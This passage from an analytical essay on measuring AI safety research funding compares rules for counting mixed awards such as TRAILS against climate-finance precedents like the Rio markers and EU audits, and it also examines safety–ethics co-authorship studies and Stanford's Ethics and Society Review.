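In the survey by Juric and colleagues, ethics probably inflated the count much less than the technical headings did. The leading technical journal, *Expert Systems with Applications*, supplied 249 articles, while the two leading ethics journals supplied 32 each. Decision trees and genetic algorithms, which are standard tools of computer science, were among the most common keywords. Juric and colleagues did not read all the papers, so some may have been ordinary machine-learning papers that mentioned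 robustness or explanation. Anyone concerned that ethics will dilute a safety total has reason to worry about these papers too.

### Who works with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) asked how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used a keyword search and then a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

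One study of conference papers labelled a paper "safety" if all its matching keywords came from a safety list, "ethics" if all came from an ethics list, and "mixed" otherwise. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Adding the ethics and mixed papers to the safety count would more than double it. The near-equal split between safety and ethics is partly due to the choice of conferences. Two conferences devoted to ethics and fairness supplied 1,349 of the papers, while the one devoted to secure and trustworthy machine learning supplied 112.

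Roytburg and Miller measured separation by homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. They calculated it as the share of co-author links that join two people with the same label. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, the share was 83.1 per cent, which Roytburg and Miller call the starkest evidence of a schism.

The figure is less stark than it looks, because 51 per cent of those 4,564 authors, all of whom had more than one paper, were "mixed", with keywords from both lists in their work. The paper's percentages for safety authors (73.5), ethics authors (68.2) and the whole network are exactly consistent if links to mixed authors are left out, so the 83.1 per cent seems to describe only authors who specialised in one field.

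Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. The figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this apparent fragility comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect everybody else.

The gap between safety and ethics researchers is real but modest. Of pairs with one author from each field, 16.9 per cent were connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when the field labels were random. Pairs of ethics authors were connected even less often, at 15 per cent. At seven steps, the difference between the two fields was no longer statistically significant.

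Co-authorship can't show whether people read each other's work or borrow each other's methods. The Edinburgh Futures Institute credits interdisciplinary teams in "responsible AI" with developing tools for red-teaming and for auditing algorithms, which it considers the most effective safety tools available. Such methods can spread without joint papers. The study also left out journals, where many lawyers and social scientists publish, so it provides little evidence about them.

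Co-authorship also can't settle what counts as safety. Surgeons and epidemiologists seldom write papers together, but both do medical research. Even if safety and ethics researchers never collaborated, a study of over-trust at a power company would still be about preventing blackouts.

Researchers have tried to bring the groups together. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a November 2023 meeting between safety researchers and people who work on fairness, accountability and ethics. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) found considerable overlap in what the different camps want from AI. Their group included people from the US government's AI standards centre, the Future of Life Institute and several universities. If more projects follow from agendas like this one, fewer grants will clearly belong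 under either heading.

### Does ELSI research change anything?

Brundage and Bryson reported that the genome programme had a poor reputation for influencing policy and laboratory work, but they cited no evaluation and didn't say who held that view.

ELSI research may have influenced policy more than its reputation suggests. In 2008 Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which bars American health insurers and employers from discriminating against people because of their genes. ELSI researchers had been studying privacy and insurance since the programme's first awards, so their work was at least relevant to the law. But patients' groups and geneticists also campaigned for it, and the early grants don't prove that the research led to an Act 18 years later. Stronger evidence would be a record like that of California's SB 53, in which a legislative committee named the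 report whose recommendations it was following.

An effect on laboratory work is harder to imagine, because a philosopher with a separate grant has no say in how a geneticist designs an experiment. Brundage and Bryson wanted technical projects to include ethics. They also wanted research grants to include extra money reserved for teaching ethics to the students who worked on them, because many students entered AI research knowing little about the dilemmas they might face.

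If ELSI research turned out to have changed nothing, that would be a reason to spend the money differently. It would no more justify leaving past spending out of a total than the failure of technical research would.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University tried a version of ethics inside technical projects, in which a large AI institute agreed not to release its grants until researchers had completed an Ethics and Society Review. Bernstein and colleagues designed and ran the review, which covers risks to society that existing review boards don't consider. American universities already have boards that review research on human subjects, but under federal rules those boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the results. Most AI research involves no human subjects, so the boards don't review it.

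Applicants submit a statement with their proposal describing the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and how the team will address them. The organisers began requiring a plan for addressing the risks after early applicants named a risk and spent the rest of the statement arguing that it was unlikely. After the institute chooses the proposals it wants to fund, at least two professors read each one, usually one from a nearby field and one from a more distant field. The panel has included philosophers, sociologists, historians and doctors. It can approve a project, ask for changes or, as a last resort, recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

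In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported every one.

One of the teams that changed more was building an AI tutor to keep students engaged over the long term. The panel pointed out that the tutor might learn to focus on the students who were easiest to keep and neglect poorer students who often drop out. It also asked whether schools would use the tutor to replace teachers. The team committed to designing the system for classrooms with a teacher present, testing it with varied groups of students, and consulting experts on equality in education throughout.

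A second group was developing sensors to measure stress at work, which employers could use to spy on staff. Its first statement promised only to take privacy seriously. After discussions, the researchers agreed to explain their privacy protections in all their papers. That might influence other engineers, but it wouldn't stop a company from selling the sensors without the protections.

The third case shows how little the process sometimes required. A project on interpreting satellite images risked helping authoritarian states with surveillance. In their initial statement, the researchers argued that the added risk was minor because such states already had the resources to collect the data for models like these. The panel questioned the assumptions behind this argument and suggested further work, but didn't ask for a response.

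In a survey of the small projects, 58 per cent of respondents said the review had influenced their research design, and all were willing to go through it again. Researchers from 23 of the 35 projects replied. If the review influenced none of the other 12 projects, the share falls to about 38 per cent. Bernstein and colleagues also didn't measure what researchers thought beforehand, and a few applicants had chosen the grant programme because of the review. The survey is decent evidence that many researchers found the process worthwhile, but it can't show that the resulting systems did less harm.

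The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the range of people involved in the research, possible misuse, and who was represented in the data. Misuse is a standard AI safety concern and the other three are more typical of AI ethics, but the same professors dealt with all four in one set of comments. Funding records would show almost none of this work. On the tutoring project, for example, one team member who specialised in inclusive education had the job of making sure the data represented different students, but her share of the grant would still appear as AI research.

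## How can a mixed award be divided, and how much does the total change?

TRAILS, the trustworthy-AI institute led from Maryland, can add between $0 and $20 million to a safety funding total, depending on the counting rule. The rule also affects how much of the funding appears to come from governments and how much from philanthropists. In the small American total worked out below, including governance research raises philanthropic funding by 75 per cent and public funding by 12 per cent.

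### All of the award or none of it

The simplest rule is to count the whole award if any of it pays for safety research. Nobody has to estimate shares, and anyone can check the figure against the funder's announcement. Open Philanthropy in effect used this rule when it listed its full grants to Georgetown's CSET under risks from advanced AI.

The whole-award rule can overstate a total but never understate it, and the error grows when separate totals are combined. If one person adds up safety funding and another adds up ethics funding, both will include the full $20 million that NSF announced for TRAILS, so their combined total will include $40 million for it.

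The primary-purpose rule counts an award in full if its main aim is safety, and otherwise not at all. A useful test for deciding the main aim comes from a guide for aid officials on Capacity4dev, the European Commission's website for development workers. Under this test, an aim is a principal one if the funder would not have paid for the project, or would have designed it differently, without that aim.

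The weakness of this rule is that a $10 million award may count in full if 55 per cent of it goes to safety research, but not at all if 45 per cent does. These errors should partly cancel out across hundreds of awards, but they may not in a small total, where one large institute can change the result by millions. They also cancel out only if people apply the rule properly, and GAO's audits of the nanotechnology programme found agencies counting projects that had only some relevance to safety.

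### Dividing by strand or project

Apportionment divides an award among its parts and counts only the parts that qualify. It is the most accurate of the four rules when there is a published budget for each strand or project. Otherwise, the compiler has to estimate the shares, usually by assuming they are equal.

British health research offers a precedent for dividing mixed awards. Rentel, Simpson and Davé (2021), in *A 10-year impact assessment of the Efficacy and Mechanism Evaluation (EME) programme*, sorted applications for medical research grants by area of health. Each application had one to five codes, and they split it equally among them, so an application with four codes counted as a quarter of an application in each area.

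Splitting an award equally among its topics is easy to repeat, but each topic's share depends on how many topics the coder counts. Suppose a $3 million project on heart disease and diabetes counts as $1.5 million for each. If a second coder notices that it also covers kidney disease, the amount for heart disease falls to $1 million. Likewise, if two institutes have the same budget, one whose website lists four strands of research will seem to spend more on each than one whose website lists six.

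Overheads are another difficulty. The *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) is the standard guide to research statistics, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In principle, it excludes what governments spend on running research programmes, such as the cost of choosing and monitoring projects, but it says these costs can be hard to separate. A compiler who divides an institute's whole award among its research strands assumes either that administration and teaching cost nothing or that each strand uses an equal share of them.

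### Fixed weights

A fixed weight turns a rough judgement about an award into a sum of money. The best-known example comes from foreign aid. The OECD asks donor countries to score their aid projects with "Rio markers", named after the UN's environmental conventions, which came out of the 1992 summit in Rio de Janeiro. There are three scores:

- A project scores 2, or "principal", if an aim such as cutting emissions was fundamental to it.
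- It scores 1, or "significant", if its documents state the aim but something else was the main reason for the project.
- It scores 0 if officials examined the project and found that it did not target the aim to any significant extent.

The score applies to the whole project, even if only part of it concerns the climate. The OECD therefore calls the markers descriptive rather than strictly quantitative. It sets no official percentage for each score, so donors choose their own when they report climate finance to the United Nations.

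The OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients applied to Climate Change* (2024) reports that 20 of the 30 donors that replied mainly used fixed weights. All of these except Switzerland, which used 85 per cent, counted "principal" projects in full. Their weights for "significant" projects varied much more. The last column of the table applies each weight to a $20 million award.

| Weight for a "significant" aim | Donors | Amount counted ($ million) |
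|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | Canada, New Zealand (50 per cent for some disaster work) | 6 |
| 40 per cent | European Union, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Sweden | 8 |
| 50 per cent | Austria, Denmark, Germany, Japan, Spain, Switzerland | 10 |
| 100 per cent | Czechia, Iceland, Poland, Slovenia | 20 |

Poland would therefore report more than three times as much as Canada for the same project. *The Climate Finance Files Methodology*, by the anti-poverty group the ONE Campaign, applies 40 per cent to every donor to make their figures comparable. ONE admits that the number is "quite arbitrary".

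Donors that judge each project separately often arrive at less than 40 per cent. France's development agency chooses a percentage for each project and works out the marker from it. Among its "significant" projects, the most common share was 22 per cent for adapting to climate change and 23 per cent for cutting emissions. In Finland, the equivalent shares were 20 and 10 per cent. The French figures are always below 50 per cent, because any project at or above that level becomes "principal", but they still suggest that 40 per cent is too high for a typical "significant" climate project. They don't establish the right weight for AI awards, which nobody seems to have measured.

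Some donors avoid fixed weights for their most varied programmes. When Denmark pays into a fund that has not yet chosen its projects, it calculates a percentage later from the fund's reports. The United Kingdom estimates the climate share of each component of a programme. Both methods would suit a research institute that awards its own small grants, though a compiler using the Danish method might have to wait years for that percentage.

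### What went wrong with the European weights

The European Union adapted the Rio markers to track climate spending across its budget, using weights of 0, 40 and 100 per cent. The European Commission reported that €216 billion, or 20.1 per cent of the 2014–2020 budget, had gone to climate action, just above the 20 per cent target. The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) estimated that this amount was at least €72 billion too high and that the true share was about 13 per cent.

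One cause was that similar projects had different weights. Rail projects counted at 100 per cent under one EU fund and at 40 per cent under two others. The auditors also found ten air transport research projects with similar descriptions and aims but different weights. When the Commission applied newer weights to old transport and energy projects, their fund's climate contribution rose from €11 billion to €21 billion.

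In other cases the weight was too generous. Forty per cent of spending on basic services and village renewal in rural areas counted as climate spending. Of the 17 such projects the auditors sampled, two were linked to climate action and ten were for local roads, which probably harmed the climate. The method had no negative weights, so a road could not count as less than zero. A safety total has the same gap, since a grant can make AI systems safer in one way and more dangerous in another.

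The auditors' estimate is also rough, and the direction of the error is much better established than its size. They reassessed the spending with the same three weights, so they could move a programme from 100 to 40 per cent but not to 65, and they described their figures as indicative.

The Commission has proposed to keep the three weights for the 2028–2034 budget and widen the target to cover the environment as well as the climate. The German Environment Agency's *Climate and environmental targeting of the new EU budget for 2028–2034 overestimated* (2026) objects that the proposal never explains what separates a 40 per cent activity from a 100 per cent one. The agency looked at the national and regional plans that make up much of the budget and calculated that seven of the 543 types of spending, or groups of them, could fill 38 per cent of the plans' green quota without proven benefits.

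That 38 per cent depends on guesses about how much the EU will spend on each activity, because several of the budgets don't exist yet. The agency's figure for income support to farmers is firmer, at about €190 billion. At a weight of 40 per cent, this support alone would fill 22.5 per cent of the quota. A study for the Commission found that a weight of about 21 per cent would better reflect the payments' climate benefit, which would cut their contribution almost in half. A wrong weight on a very large item can therefore change the total more than hundreds of small mistakes.

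The agency also criticises the plan to use the highest weight when an activity serves several aims. Support for farmers in mountain areas has weights of 40 per cent for each of two climate aims and 100 per cent for the environment, so under the plan all of the support would count. The agency would use the average, 60 per cent. A compiler who scored AI awards separately for technical safety and governance would also have to choose between the highest score and the average.

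Fixed weights can still work for AI if they are based on evidence. A weight only has to be right on average. Someone compiling the total could read the budgets and project lists of 30 mixed awards, work out what share of each was safety research, and apply the average share to the rest. Awards as large as TRAILS would still need individual assessment.

### TRAILS under the four rules

TRAILS publishes no budget for its four strands of research, so dividing its award requires an assumption. The table splits the money equally, with $5 million each for participatory design, technical methods, sense-making and governance.

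| Counting rule | Amount counted ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Whole award | 20 |
| Primary purpose | 0 or 20 |
| Apportionment, governance strand only | 5 |
| Apportionment, technical strand only | 5 |
| Apportionment, technical and governance strands | 10 |
| Fixed weight of 40 per cent | 8 |

The primary-purpose rule gives two answers because people can reasonably disagree about the institute's main aim. The award's abstract, in HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, lists "fostering AI innovation while keeping communities safe, engaged, and informed" as one goal. It also states that AI can cause harm and that untrustworthy systems will slow AI adoption. Someone who defines safety as preventing any harm from AI could call it the main aim and count $20 million. Someone who means only preventing catastrophes would probably conclude that NSF would have funded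 TRAILS anyway, and count nothing.

The 40 per cent weight assumes that safety is a "significant" aim of TRAILS, which fits the abstract quite well. If a coder chose "principal" instead, the amount would be $20 million.

The institute's seed grants provide a rough check on the equal split. According to the ranges TRAILS published, the three governance projects received a total of $205,000 to $460,000 of the $1.95 million awarded, or 11 to 24 per cent. That share of the whole award would be $2.1 million to $4.7 million. The same calculation for the six technical projects gives $4.4 million to $9.3 million.

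Judging by these grants, $5 million is probably a little too high for governance and may be too low for technical research. But the 17 projects in that sample account for only a tenth of the award, so the full split may differ.

The equal split also leaves nothing for teaching and administration. If these took a fifth of the award, each strand would receive $4 million, and technical and governance research together would receive $8 million. The 40 per cent weight also gives $8 million, but this is a coincidence and doesn't make either figure more reliable.

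### A small total, counted three ways

Most of the programmes described so far don't separate technical research from governance. A small total can still be added up for the United States around 2023, using two public programmes and a tally of philanthropic grants.

One of the two public programmes, TRAILS, has $20 million over five years, or $4 million a year. Of that, $1 million is for technical work, $1 million is for governance and $2 million is for the other two strands. NSF planned $20 million for the other programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, over 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of that, leaving $15 million of public money, or $7.5 million a year, all for technical work.

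The 2026 tally lists philanthropic grants in 2023 of $24.6 million for technical safety and $18.4 million for governance. It has no category for research on ethics or social science.

| What counts | Public ($ million a year) | Philanthropic ($ million a year) | Both ($ million a year) | Public to philanthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research only | 8.5 | 24.6 | 33.1 | 1 to 2.9 |
| Technical and governance research | 9.5 | 43.0 | 52.5 | 1 to 4.5 |
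| All components | 11.5 | 43.0 | 54.5 | 1 to 3.7 |

Including governance raises the combined total by 59 per cent, and adding the remaining components raises it by another 4 per cent. The ratio moves in both directions because philanthropists supply nearly all the governance money in this sample, while all the money added in the last step comes from TRAILS.

The ratios don't show how much the American government spends on safety compared with philanthropists, because the public column has only two programmes, while the tally tried to cover philanthropic grants across the field. Adding another $30 million, the amount that the National Nuclear Security Administration wanted for red-teaming, would reverse the result in the first row by raising public spending to $38.5 million, well above the philanthropic figure.

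The last row is also uneven because it includes all of TRAILS's social research but none of the philanthropists'. Foundations that fund such work usually record it under another heading, as Coefficient Giving does. The $43 million is therefore a minimum for "all components", and the true ratio would favour philanthropists more.

A compiler's choice of public programmes affects the last row most. Responsible AI UK has £35 million over four years, or about $11 million a year at $1.25 to the pound. Including it would nearly double public spending on all components, from $11.5 million to about $22.4 million. Philanthropists would then appear to spend only 1.9 times as much as public funders. The programme has no published split, so we can't say how much it would change the other two rows.

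The table sorts research by kind, regardless of how severe the harm is. If the total covered only research on severe harm from AI, as the earlier sections recommend, it might exclude most or all of TRAILS. Without TRAILS, public spending would be $7.5 million in every row. Philanthropic spending would be 3.3 times that amount for technical research alone, and 5.7 times with governance included.

### Comparing totals that cover different things

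The easiest mistake is to compare the public figure from one row with the philanthropic figure from another. A government's safety line may leave out governance research, while a foundation's safety total usually includes it. Someone who makes this mistake would divide $43 million in philanthropic funding by $8.5 million in public funding and report that philanthropists outspend the government by five to one.

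Both figures are correct for what they cover, but the comparison is wrong because the philanthropists' figure includes $18.4 million of governance research, while the government's figure leaves out its $1 million. Philanthropists spend 2.9 times as much as the government on technical research alone, and 4.5 times as much when both totals include governance research.

A critic of philanthropy could make the opposite mistake by comparing all the public money in the table with only the philanthropists' technical grants, which gives a ratio of 2.1 to one. The same awards can therefore be used to support any claim from "about twice as much" to "five times as much".

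Rewriting the definitions doesn't remove the problem if each side applies them differently. British health funders had a similar problem. According to UKRI's *Health research*, each could say how much it spent on cancer research, but their figures were inconsistent because they used different definitions, methods and periods. In 2004 they designed a shared classification.

Analysts now apply the same coding system to grants from both government bodies and charities, so UKRI's *Largest study of UK health research funding released today* could report that cancer's share of the funding fell from 20.3 per cent in 2004 to 16.8 per cent in 2022. AI safety has no equivalent system, so anyone comparing governments with foundations has to read and code both sets of grants.

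### Two coders

Two people should code every award without seeing each other's answers. For nine of the 17 TRAILS projects, a reasonable person might have chosen a different category, so a total based on one person's judgement could easily have been different. The European auditors examined the weights the Commission had given to 24 research projects and thought nine of them unreasonable.

The compiler should then publish how often the two coders agreed. A simple percentage can mislead when most awards are obviously not about safety. Suppose two coders sort 100 awards and each marks ten as safety research. If they both mark the same five, and each marks five that the other rejects, they still agree on 90 of the 100.

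Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that we would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, both coders would say "safety" by chance 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and "not safety" 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Many researchers would regard 0.44 as moderate and rewrite their instructions before coding the rest.

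Kappa gives every award equal weight, but a funding total depends on the awards' sizes. A dispute over TRAILS affects the total far more than ten disputes over $50,000 grants, so the compiler should also publish how much money the coders disagreed about. High agreement doesn't prove that the coders are right, since two people who both misread "deceptive alignment" in the Canadian study of simulated empathy would still agree. For the largest doubtful awards, it is worth asking the funder, as GAO's auditors did.

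### Shared grants and different years

When two funders share a project, each should count only its own money. In the OECD manual's example, a government institute has a budget of 10 million, of which 3 million comes from outside contracts. The government's figure should be 7 million, because the other 3 million is already in someone else's budget. The total above includes Safe Learning-Enabled Systems on the same basis.

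The philanthropic total could still be wrong, because the 2026 tally may not include Open Philanthropy's $5 million for the NSF programme. If it doesn't, philanthropic spending on technical research should be about $2.5 million a year higher. The European Commission made a larger mistake of this kind when it counted money from national governments in one EU fund's climate spending. According to the European Court of Auditors, this overstated the EU's own contribution by €1.5 billion.

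Multi-year awards should be spread over the years they cover. The philanthropic tally records grants by date, so it leaves out CSET in 2023. Adding the average of about $15 million a year that CSET received from Open Philanthropy would raise philanthropic spending on technical and governance research from $43 million to about $58 million. But spreading only CSET's funding would mix two methods, so a better count would spread every grant over its own term.

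Compilers also have to choose between money promised, committed and spent. The University of Maryland College of Information's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)* lists $7,626,273 awarded "to date". That is less than half of what NSF had committed by September 2025. It exactly matches HigherGov's otherwise puzzling budget table, so both figures probably come from an earlier stage of the award.

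No single basis is right for every purpose, but a compiler should use the same one for every funder where possible and name the exceptions. In the OECD's climate survey, 12 donors reported what they had paid out, six reported what they had committed, and seven used another basis, often a mixture.

### Separate lines

The most useful safeguard is to publish the parts as well as the total. For TRAILS, that would mean listing $1 million a year for technical research, $1 million for governance and $2 million for the rest, with a note that the equal split is an assumption. An award that nobody can divide should have its own line, "mixed, not divided", so that the technical figure doesn't include a hidden guess.

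Readers usually can't separate the parts once a compiler has combined them. Most of the EU's climate figures merge money for cutting emissions with money for adapting to a warmer world. The auditors concluded that nobody could work out what share of the budget was for either one.

The compiler should also publish a list of awards with their amounts, dates, codes and weights. The OECD's manual recommends making such percentages as open as possible so that others can review and update them. If the weights change later, the compiler should keep the old series available so that readers don't mistake the effect of a new method for an increase in funding.

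ONE's website has sliders that let readers choose how much of each type of project to count in its climate figures. A safety total could have the same feature, so a reader who thinks governance should count in full and ethics not at all could see the result.
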